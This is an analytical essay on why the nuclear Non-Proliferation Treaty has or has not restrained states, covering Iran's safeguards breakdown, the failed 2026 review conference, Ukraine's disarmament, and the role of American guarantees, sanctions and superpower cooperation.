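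Referral took more than three years from the first exposure, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and many board members wanted to give the talks time. The delay may have been worthwhile. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in the fall of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret sites. This is probably the best evidence from the four cases that discovery changed a member's behaviour. But American forces had just invaded Iraq, and Iran may have feared that it would be next.

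Iran continued to enrich uranium after 2003, except for a suspension during talks. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. The 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium stock and required it to apply the Additional Protocol. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and in April it began enriching some uranium to 60 percent. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades.

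### The treaty's best record and the exit clause

No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon while it was a treaty member under full safeguards, which is the best single fact in the treaty's favor. Lack of interest does not fully explain this record, because several members wanted a bomb, and Iraq and Libya spent years trying to build one. The record also fits the idea that having to hide a program makes it slower and more likely to fail.

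North Korea is the closest to an exception. American intelligence estimated in the 1990s that it might already have one or two bombs. Nobody has shown that it assembled one before January 2003, but if it did, it was then a treaty member with a safeguards agreement, though it never fully complied with that agreement. Mismanagement in Iraq and Libya also contributed to the record, since their programs might have produced no weapon even without inspections.

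A member can also do most of the work of building a bomb legally and then leave the treaty, which does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing under inspection. Japan, for example, has a reprocessing plant and tonnes of separated plutonium, all under safeguards. A member that has highly enriched uranium can withdraw on three months' notice under Article X, and it no longer has to admit inspectors once it leaves. On this view, the treaty's perfect record is partly a matter of definition, because a state that wants a bomb and plans ahead will withdraw before finishing it.

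North Korea did almost exactly this, but it is the only state to have tried it in more than half a century. A government that leaves reveals to every enemy what it may be planning, when it is most vulnerable to attack. In 2009 the Security Council also tried to make leaving less attractive by affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew, and by encouraging suppliers to require the return of their equipment and material. These measures may deter a state that depends on foreign fuel, but would do little to deter one with its own enrichment plants.

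A treaty member that seeks a bomb has to hide its work, stop short of a weapon or leave, and the treaty is better at forcing that choice than at preventing a bomb. Each option gives other governments time, information or a public reason to act that they would not have without the treaty.

### Violations that governments kept quiet

Governments with evidence of cheating do not always share it, although the chain of discovery and response assumes that they will. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found, partly from declassified American records, that the United States sometimes kept quiet about other countries' nuclear violations. Officials feared that publicity would damage the regime. Governments that learned how much cheating was going on might lose confidence in the rules and start their own programs, and a violator's rivals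 might feel they had to respond.

This fits Kaplow's theory that members comply as long as they think enough others will. If he is right, hiding a violation can preserve compliance, at least for a while. But it also means that some of the members' confidence in one another was based on a record that left out violations. Governments that later discovered the concealment would have reason to doubt other reassurances too.

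The United States forced Taiwan, then under IAEA inspection, to give up suspected weapons work in 1977 and again in 1988, mostly through private pressure. For much of that time, Taiwan would have appeared in the public record as a compliant member of the treaty. This case should count as evidence that American pressure worked, but a study that relies on public records may credit the treaty instead.

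It is harder to establish why governments keep secrets about nuclear programs than to show that they do. In the 1980s American presidents certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device, despite growing evidence of its program, because they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan was outside the treaty, so the case does not contradict Carnegie and Carson, but it shows that governments can stay silent to protect a useful partner as well as to protect the nonproliferation regime. Determining which motive mattered requires records of officials' private reasoning, and for recent cases most of those are still secret.

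### Norms and the case of Ukraine

A treaty can also affect behavior without inspectors, by changing what governments regard as acceptable. In the 1950s many officials saw nuclear weapons as a normal ambition for a modern state. In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Maria Rost Rublee argues that the NPT helped change this view, and studies its effect in Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany.

Rublee borrows three mechanisms from social psychology. Leaders may be persuaded that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. They may imitate states they admire. Or they may still want a bomb but give it up to avoid disapproval and gain acceptance, which she calls social conformity. Only persuasion clearly changes what a government wants. Conformity is much harder to separate from self-interest, since a state that faces disapproval can lose trade, aid and allies. Egypt, for example, ratified the treaty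 in 1981, when it was seeking American aid and foreign reactors.

Ukraine is a harder test because it already had nuclear weapons on its territory. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, the world's third-largest arsenal, though Moscow kept the missile launch codes. Ukraine had declared in July 1990, before independence, that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, it promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

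Many members of the Ukrainian parliament then had second thoughts. They wanted compensation and guarantees against Russia, and claimed that Ukraine owned the weapons even if it did not intend to keep them. Mariana Budjeryn, using Ukrainian archives and interviews, argues that the treaty was important at this point. Because of the NPT's 1967 cutoff, Ukraine could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its leaders argued for a special status as the owner of an inherited arsenal, but the treaty had no such category. If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have been outside the rules from the start, as a new state that wanted to join Europe.

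Ukraine settled for less than it had asked for. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to provide reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads. The Ukrainian parliament approved accession to the NPT in November, and Ukraine joined on 5 December. On the same day it received assurances about its borders in the Budapest Memorandum, which did not commit anyone to defend it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

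Timing, private records and comparisons between countries could separate the influence of a norm from that of interest. The 1990 declaration came before anyone had offered Ukraine money or assurances, which is evidence of a norm, but memories of the Chernobyl accident were fresh, and giving up Soviet weapons was also a way to escape Soviet command. Private records are useful because officials who reject a bomb as improper even in secret have less reason to pretend. Budjeryn's evidence helps here, but it mostly shows officials working out what the treaty allowed and the consequences of breaking it. Belarus and Kazakhstan faced the same rules as Ukraine and also disarmed, despite having different relations with Russia, but all three were under American pressure to do so.

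Ukraine's behavior after its interests changed may be the most revealing evidence. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, which made the case for a Ukrainian bomb much stronger. Yet Ukraine has stayed in the treaty and started no known weapons program. This might reflect a norm, but Ukraine also depends on Western arms and money that it could lose if it tried to build a bomb. On balance, the treaty seems to have limited the choices Ukraine's leaders thought they had and increased what they would lose by keeping the weapons, but it doesn't seem to have been their main reason for giving the weapons up.

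Iran's leaders have also described their restraint in normative terms. In Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran was still committed to a religious decree against atomic weapons by its late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but added that nobody knew what would happen in the future. He would have less reason to add this caveat if he held the norm for its own sake.

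### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the line, but Iran refused to accept it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

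The earlier failures had other causes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the non-nuclear-weapon states were also unhappy that the five recognized nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

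The 2026 review conference's failure to agree on a final document does not change any country's legal duties, as UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu pointed out in the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Conferences also failed to agree on one in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and members did not leave the treaty in large numbers afterwards. Whether a conference agrees on a document is therefore a poor measure of whether the treaty restrains countries.

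The omissions members accepted in search of agreement are more worrying. The final draft left out North Korea's weapons program, apparently because Russia objected, and cut long passages on Iran's safeguards violations to a single disputed paragraph. If governments watch how others treat cheating before deciding whether to comply, members' inability to name the one country that left the treaty and built a bomb gives them little reassurance. The United Nations still counts 191 parties, including North Korea, because members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

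### Iran's membership and the missing uranium

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said on 23 November 2026 that Iran was still a party to the NPT and had not decided whether to leave, the Russian agency Sputnik reported. He also said Iran remained committed to its obligations, according to the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru.

Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that parliament had been debating withdrawal that month. But according to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az, the chair of parliament's national security committee said deputies would pass the bills only after the country's leadership had decided. Rezaei has said that the decision depends on American behavior and that Iran might leave if attacks on it resume. The bills may therefore be more useful to Iran as a threat than as a plan, though they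 would make it easier to leave quickly.

Iran's membership in the treaty currently gives inspectors very little access. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and that their only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, which means it can no longer confirm that uranium it once measured is still in the same place.

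The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Nobody outside Iran can establish how much survived the bombing or where it is now.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

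IAEA head Rafael Grossi calls access a legal obligation in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says that continuing threats of attack make inspections unsafe, and that the United States, as a member of the IAEA board, could use the results to choose targets, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports that in June a senior Iranian diplomat also tied access to a final agreement with Washington and an end to all sanctions. The safety argument has some force, since a state that expects its declared sites to become targets has less reason to declare them, but it does not explain why Iran would make access wait for the end of sanctions.

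In Iran, the accounting for nuclear material has now broken down, though it worked even in Iraq before 1991. The treaty's best record is that no member has built a weapon while its safeguards agreement was in force. Iran is still such a member, so it would break that record if it secretly built a weapon today. If it withdrew first, the record would stand, but the IAEA would lose its legal right to look for the uranium.

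## Alliances, sanctions and superpower cooperation

Many of the states best able to build a bomb during the Cold War, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, relied on an American promise to defend them. This reliance gave the United States influence over their nuclear plans whether or not they had joined the NPT. Iran has no nuclear-armed ally that has made it such a promise.

That influence took three forms. A promise of protection, or security guarantee, reduces an ally's need for a bomb. A threat to withdraw the protection gives the ally more to lose by building one. Sanctions also give a state more to lose, by cutting off trade, loans or aid, and they can work on any state that depends on the country imposing them, even without an alliance. Guarantees and threats conflict, because a threat works only if the ally believes that the protection might end, and that doubt makes the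 guarantee less reassuring.

### Protection as a substitute for a bomb

A nuclear guarantee is hard to believe because the protector promises to fight an enemy that could destroy the protector's cities. In 1961 President Charles de Gaulle of France, which had tested its first bomb the year before, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Statistical studies disagree about how well security guarantees work. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2013) combined data on many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter 2014) tested three kinds of commitment separately. It found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons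 stationed in a country reduce its motive to build its own, only very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

These results may conflict because some promises of protection are much more convincing than others. Narang found that non-nuclear states were less likely to pursue a bomb if their alliance with a nuclear power had more precise terms and stronger institutions. An analysis that counts every alliance equally would not detect this difference. But a threatened state may refuse the more convincing kinds of protection. Reiter points out that hosting another country's nuclear weapons, for example, could draw the host into a war it wants to avoid.

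American security guarantees were often not enough by themselves to keep allies from exploring or pursuing nuclear weapons. According to Gene Gerzhoy's figures, reported by Miller (2016) in *Article Review 50*, 12 of 27 American clients did so during the Cold War. That is a much higher share than among other states, since Bleek counts only 31 states worldwide that ever explored the option. However, this comparison is a poor test of whether guarantees reduced proliferation, because the United States gave its strongest promises to countries with dangerous enemies, and those countries had the most reason to want a bomb.

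### Motive and opportunity

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, try to explain which states succeed in building a bomb. They argue that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm guarantee of protection have decided that nuclear weapons are essential to their security. But a state also needs the opportunity to finish building one. Its enemies have a reason to attack before the bomb is ready, and they are more likely to do so if the state is weak and has no protector.

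This leaves a weak, unprotected state in the worst position, because it has a strong motive to build a bomb but its enemies can stop it fairly easily, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. A weak state with complete protection could build a bomb more safely but would gain less from it. The weak states most likely to succeed should therefore be those with a protector strong enough to discourage an attack but unwilling to help against every enemy. Pakistan in the 1980s fits this description well. The United States supported it against Soviet forces in Afghanistan but would not defend it against India, the enemy it wanted a bomb to deter.

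As Miller points out, Monteiro and Debs's theory implies that West Germany should have seen little benefit in a bomb, yet its leaders wanted one. West Germany's only serious enemy was the Soviet Union, which the United States also feared, and it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever given an ally. The United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons.

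### West Germany

Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that even a government that trusts its protector today may want a bomb as insurance, because it cannot know what a later president will do. To dissuade it, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally keeps pursuing a bomb and promise to continue it if the ally stops. The threat should work best on an ally that cannot defend itself.

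Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise helped persuade other governments to let West Germany rearm and join NATO, but it did not rule out making weapons elsewhere. In 1956 the press reported an American plan for large cuts in conventional forces, and Adenauer feared that American troops would leave Europe. His government began secret talks with France and Italy on developing nuclear weapons together. De Gaulle ended the project after he returned to power in 1958.

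Meanwhile, the United States shared its nuclear arsenal with its allies. Under a NATO program, West German forces trained to use American warheads guarded by American soldiers. In 1960, congressional inspectors found that American control over the warheads had become dangerously weak in practice, and the Kennedy administration wanted to tighten it. When Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle in January 1963, American officials warned that the United States might withdraw its troops if West Germany sided with France against it. West Germany stayed close to Washington and that summer signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

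The United States had also proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with American nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. President Lyndon Johnson abandoned the idea, and according to Miller this damaged the American assurances and led West German leaders to consider nuclear weapons again. NATO then set up a group in which West Germany could help plan nuclear strategy, and American troops stayed. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

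American pressure clearly mattered, but it does not explain very well why West Germany signed when it did. Willy Brandt had become chancellor only the month before, and he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which had long insisted that West Germany give up the nuclear option. A more hostile government might have held out longer under the same pressure. Miller also finds it unclear how many troops, or how much say in nuclear planning, an ally needs before it feels secure.

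Many datasets leave out West Germany's nuclear ambitions. This makes American protection look more successful than it was, because a country that hosted American troops and nuclear weapons appears never to have wanted a bomb of its own.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had a defense treaty with the United States from 1953 and hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958. But in 1969 President Richard Nixon told Asian allies they would have to provide most of the manpower for their own defense, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons program around this time.

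American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons program in 1974. In June 1975, President Park Chung Hee said publicly that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. Over the following months, American officials told his government that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger the whole relationship, including military support and the financing of a nuclear power station. They also repeated that the United States would defend South Korea if it was attacked. Park gave up the plant early in 1976.

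President Jimmy Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw American ground troops led South Korean officials to discuss building a bomb again. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and Park died that year. His successor ended what remained of the program while seeking American support for his own rule.

South Korea's interest in a bomb rose when American protection looked doubtful, which supports the view that security guarantees limited proliferation. But reassurance alone did not make Park give up the French reprocessing plant. South Korea had ratified the NPT nine months before he gave it up, and the treaty allowed such plants under inspection. The case is therefore better evidence of the effect of American pressure than of the treaty.

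Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. A military institute drew up plans for a bomb, and in 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada similar to the one that later produced India's plutonium. The United States blocked Taiwan's attempts to buy reprocessing equipment in Europe. It was also improving relations with China, and removed its own nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974.

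When evidence of reprocessing work in Taiwan emerged in 1976, American officials demanded that Taiwan stop, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that it would. The following year the United States threatened to end the nuclear cooperation that Taiwan needed for its power stations, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing laboratory. Work later resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The American government then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

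In 1988 the United States could not threaten to withdraw a formal guarantee from Taiwan, because it had ended their defense treaty eight years earlier. Taiwan still needed American arms and reactor fuel, so the pressure was more like a threat of sanctions. Taiwan's renewed nuclear work also shows that a dependent state may cheat if it thinks it can keep the work secret. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed earlier American threats but continued because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway.

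### Sanctions that deter

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programs that have already started. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that American sanctions stopped a program in only three of 22 cases. It argues that this figure misses most of their effect because the states with the most to lose from sanctions never start a program.

Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 15 of them depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection. A credible threat of sanctions persuades 14 of the 15 not to start. The other one doubts the threat, starts a program and gives it up when the United States imposes sanctions. The five governments that do not depend on the United States build bombs despite sanctions. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find one success in six cases, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20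 governments.

Miller argues that the threat became credible when Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full inspections. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before then and did not expect such a strong response, so pressure could still stop them. In country data from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start weapons programs after the late 1970s.

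Nicholas Miller of Brown University notes that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple have done so since. The decline is smaller in Hymans's list, but all four of its projects from 1980 onwards were in states that did not depend on the United States. Miller's argument explains both why fewer states tried and which ones kept trying.

The timing is less helpful for separating these causes, because suppliers began to coordinate their export controls at almost the same time as Congress passed its laws, and the NPT had come into force only six years earlier. Miller controlled for treaty membership and still found a similar pattern. But Fuhrmann, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, notes that the treaty may also have affected states that had not joined, and that this may account for some of the change Miller dates to 1976.

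Threats of sanctions also need to come with a promise to lift the sanctions if the state complies. Miller (2019) recommends granting prompt, meaningful relief and not withholding it over unrelated disputes. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, other governments had more reason to doubt that a nuclear concession would bring lasting relief.

### The exception made for Pakistan

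Pakistan began its program in 1972, before the American laws existed. In 1976 the United States offered it attack aircraft if it would cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and threatened to cut off aid if it went ahead. Pakistan refused to cancel. The United States suspended aid in 1977 and restored it after France backed out of the sale, then suspended it again in April 1979 over a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta.

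That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Hal Brands quotes the American defense secretary, Harold Brown, explaining the new policy towards Pakistan's nuclear program: "we will now set that aside for the time being". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years. The United States cut off most aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan had acquired the bomb.

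In his dissertation, Miller (2014) compared Pakistan with Taiwan and concluded that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing nuclear program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. In Pakistan, these conditions were never all present at once. In the late 1970s it received too little American aid for a cutoff to hurt it badly. In the 1980s it received much more, but its leaders could see that the United States needed them. Pakistan's success in building nuclear weapons is therefore consistent with Miller's theory.

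It fits less well with his claim that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons in every case. In the roundtable, the historian Jayita Sarkar lists other exceptions, including American inaction over India's nuclear ambitions in 1966 and waivers that let fuel shipments to India continue after 1978. She argues that a policy that gives way whenever it conflicts with another interest is a case-by-case policy. She also doubts how much American sanctions could have hurt Japan and the richer European allies in the 1970s, because the United States needed their help to manage the world economy.

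The exception for Pakistan had harmful consequences, as Pakistani nuclear technology later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. Dalton (2026) adds in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that Pakistan is reportedly developing long-range missiles, which some American officials worry are meant to deter the United States.

### Why the superpowers worked together

The historian Francis Gavin treats guarantees, threats and sanctions as parts of a single American policy, which he calls "strategies of inhibition". He argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a major aim of American strategy after 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting an open world economy. The United States used legal tools such as treaties, coercive tools such as sanctions, and reassuring tools such as alliances. It applied them to friends as well as enemies, because a nuclear-armed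 friend could start a crisis that the United States could not control.

The inhibition theory explains why the United States sometimes quarreled with allies over weapons that would have strengthened them against the Soviet Union. But Macdonald, reviewing Gavin's work in the forum by Maddux and Macdonald, wonders which policies would not count as inhibition. If aid, troop deployments and shared nuclear weapons all count, almost any American policy can look like support for the theory. The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that in the late 1950s the United States put strengthening NATO ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

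American policy also had to take account of what the Soviet Union would do. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses game theory to explain why two rivals enforced the same rule. It models the two superpowers and the other states, which must decide whether to arm. A nuclear ally can help its superpower against the other side, but it also becomes harder to control, as France and China had both shown by the mid-1960s.

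A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants a bomb. A superpower gains 1 point if its own ally gets a bomb and loses 4 if the rival's ally does. Each cell lists the American result first.

| | Soviet ally has no bomb | Soviet ally gets a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **American ally has no bomb** | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| **American ally gets a bomb** | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

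Each superpower is 1 point better off if it lets its own ally have a bomb, whatever the other side does. But if both do so, each loses 3 points, so both prefer a deal that stops both allies. Such a deal can last if each side knows the other would respond to cheating by arming its own friends. Kennedy worried about such a response in the Middle East, where he thought Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons.

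Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could sustain this cooperation only because most states complied voluntarily. Suppose the superpowers can force 10 states to give up the bomb, and only 10 out of 100 want one regardless of what others do. The other 90 would rather live in a world with few nuclear states, so they won't build bombs as long as they expect the 10 to fail. If 30 states wanted a bomb regardless, 20 of them would escape pressure. Their neighbors might then decide to build bombs too, and the superpowers would have even more states to stop.

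The model therefore combines two common accounts of the NPT. One treats it as a grand bargain, in which most states give up the bomb in return for restraint by others and access to nuclear energy. The other treats it as a cartel run by the nuclear powers. In Coe and Vaynman's version, the bargain makes enforcement easier, and enforcement reassures the states that accepted the bargain.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it, and found support for its predictions. Coe says in the roundtable that from the mid-1960s the United States opposed a bomb in every other state it suspected of wanting or being able to build one, including some that never tried. In one example of superpower cooperation, the Soviet Union told the United States in August 1977 that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site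 in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to call off the test.

However, superpower opposition did not always end a nuclear program. South Africa built a bomb two years later. In 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT, on the understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons. Data on the superpowers' reactions can show that they shared a policy, but the conclusion that this policy substantially reduced proliferation depends more on the model.

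Nuti also disagrees about why the cooperation began. He thinks the main cause was the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left American cities open to attack and made both superpowers want stability in Europe. In his view, the Soviet Union's main nuclear worry was always West Germany, not China. If he is right, limiting proliferation was one part of a wider settlement between the superpowers, but this would not make their cooperation less effective.

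### Treaty or power?

If the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT partly to control their own allies, it makes little sense to credit either the treaty or superpower pressure alone with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, question the familiar view that the nuclear powers gave up something substantial in return for other states' promise not to acquire these weapons. Gheorghe cites research by Dane Swango showing that Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear help largely continued existing US practice.

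The treaty still made superpower pressure easier to apply. Washington could ask West Germany to accept a rule that applied to nearly every country, instead of a restriction aimed at Germans, and each superpower had publicly promised the other not to give nuclear weapons to its allies. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty also made sanctions easier to justify, especially when many countries had to join in. Without the treaty, the United States could still have threatened South Korea, but it would have had more trouble persuading France and Canada to withhold their technology.

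Because the treaty and superpower pressure worked together, statistical estimates may attribute some of the effect of that pressure to the treaty. The treaty was less effective with members that did not depend on the United States, such as Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, all of which cheated.

The main objection to treating the NPT as a tool the superpowers built to manage their rivalry is that it outlived the Cold War. Such a tool might have been expected to fall out of use after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but France and China joined the treaty in 1992, members made it permanent in 1995, and inspections became stricter.

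Part of the answer is that the great powers still wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States was strong enough in the 1990s to do much of the enforcement itself, and Russia later helped negotiate the 2015 agreement with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. But their self-interest does not explain why so many weaker states agreed to make the treaty permanent. Coe and Vaynman's model can explain it, because most of these states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and had never needed much pressure.

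Great-power cooperation has since become much weaker. The Quincy Institute reports that Russian support for action against Iran and North Korea began to falter after the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia now buys weapons from both countries. Since 2018, China has called for sanctions relief for North Korea. If enforcement depends on the great powers working together, the treaty is less secure now than in the first years after the Cold War.

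### Doubts about American protection

Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and to a domestic consensus that made its promises credible. Allies now have reason to doubt those promises. An ally that loses faith in American protection has more reason to build a bomb and less to fear from a threat to withdraw that protection. Sanctions also hurt an ally less if it relies less on American trade.

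Dalton writes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under American nuclear protection. He finds some public debate about nuclear options in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Sweden, as well as in Ukraine, which has no such protection. He links this debate to growing threats from Russia, China and North Korea, and to the Trump administration's tendency to treat allies as free riders.

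A survey from November 2023 to March 2024 gives some idea of how much American protection matters. In it, 110 foreign policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO members rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 5. Average support was 1.9. It rose to about 2.35 if the United States refused to defend the country or withdrew its troops, to 2.18 if the United States threatened not to defend the country unless it spent more on defense, and to 2.06 if the country doubled its defense spending without any American threat.

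Nearly half of the respondents said the American alliance was the most important reason their country was not seeking a bomb. The next most common reasons were international norms and national identity. Most respondents still opposed acquiring a bomb after imagining that the United States had abandoned them. This suggests that norms or a lack of interest would keep many European governments from seeking a bomb for some time without American protection.

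The survey also fits Gerzhoy's view that a conditional threat harms an ally's confidence less than simply leaving, although the threat in the survey concerned defense spending, not a weapons program. The sample was small and did not represent all European officials. Respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage the United States from leaving, in which case the real effect of abandonment would be even smaller. On the other hand, they answered a question about a hypothetical event before Trump returned to office.

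The idea has much more support in South Korea, where polls regularly find that about 70 percent of the public favors having nuclear weapons. In a 2024 survey by Victor Cha, 53 percent of South Korean elites were opposed, but a majority favored a bomb if the United States returned to an "America First" policy that belittled allies. The United States and South Korea had tried to settle the question in 2023, when the United States promised South Korea a greater say in nuclear planning and South Korea repeated its commitment to the NPT. This was similar to the bargain NATO offered West Germany in the 1960s.

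But in November 2025 the United States also said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. In the 1970s it had threatened the whole alliance to stop South Korea from getting a reprocessing plant. South Korea would remain within the treaty, but with enrichment and reprocessing plants it could build a bomb much faster if it later decided to leave.

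Much of the European debate is about finding another protector. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how France's nuclear weapons might protect its European allies, and leaders in Germany and Poland showed interest. A French guarantee would not add a nuclear state, but France has far fewer warheads than the United States, and the French president alone would decide whether to use French weapons. Germany would face an extra legal obstacle to building its own bomb, because it renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify.

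An ally that tried to build a bomb would be vulnerable for several years before it had a useful arsenal. Dalton thinks its enemies might use sabotage, economic pressure or even force. China has already frozen tourism to South Korea and cut off critical minerals to Japan over disputes that probably mattered much less to China than a Japanese or South Korean bomb would. The United States would have to choose between imposing the sanctions its laws require, which could end the alliance, and tolerating the program, which would signal to other allies that they could do the same.

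None of these allies is known to have started a weapons program. If American protection keeps weakening and they still do not start one, then the treaty, the norm against nuclear weapons or the fear of attack probably mattered more to them than the American guarantee did.

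## How the causes combine and how well they predict

Most states have never explored nuclear weapons, and many of those that did stopped before launching a program. Inspections, sanctions and alliances may explain some of this restraint. But Hymans (2006) argues in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* that most governments did not see a bomb as useful or desirable. He estimates that only about a fifth of the states able to build one had done so, and notes that this gap between ability and possession had existed for a long time. If he is right, the puzzle is why a few governments wanted nuclear weapons.

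### Why some governments want a bomb

The usual explanation for why states build nuclear weapons is security. A government that faces a nuclear-armed rival builds its own bomb if it can, and otherwise looks for a nuclear-armed ally. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this the security model and compares it with two others. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote a bomb because it brings them money, influence or votes, and a foreign threat mainly gives them a chance to make their case. In the norms model, governments want a bomb as a symbol of a modern state, but they may also reject it because they think respectable states do not build one.

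Sagan accepts that the security model fits more cases than the other models do, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. But he objects that scholars often start from a decision to build a bomb and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. Comparing countries under similar threat is a better test. In the 1950s West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden had about as much reason as France to fear the Soviet Union and doubt American protection, but only France built a bomb.

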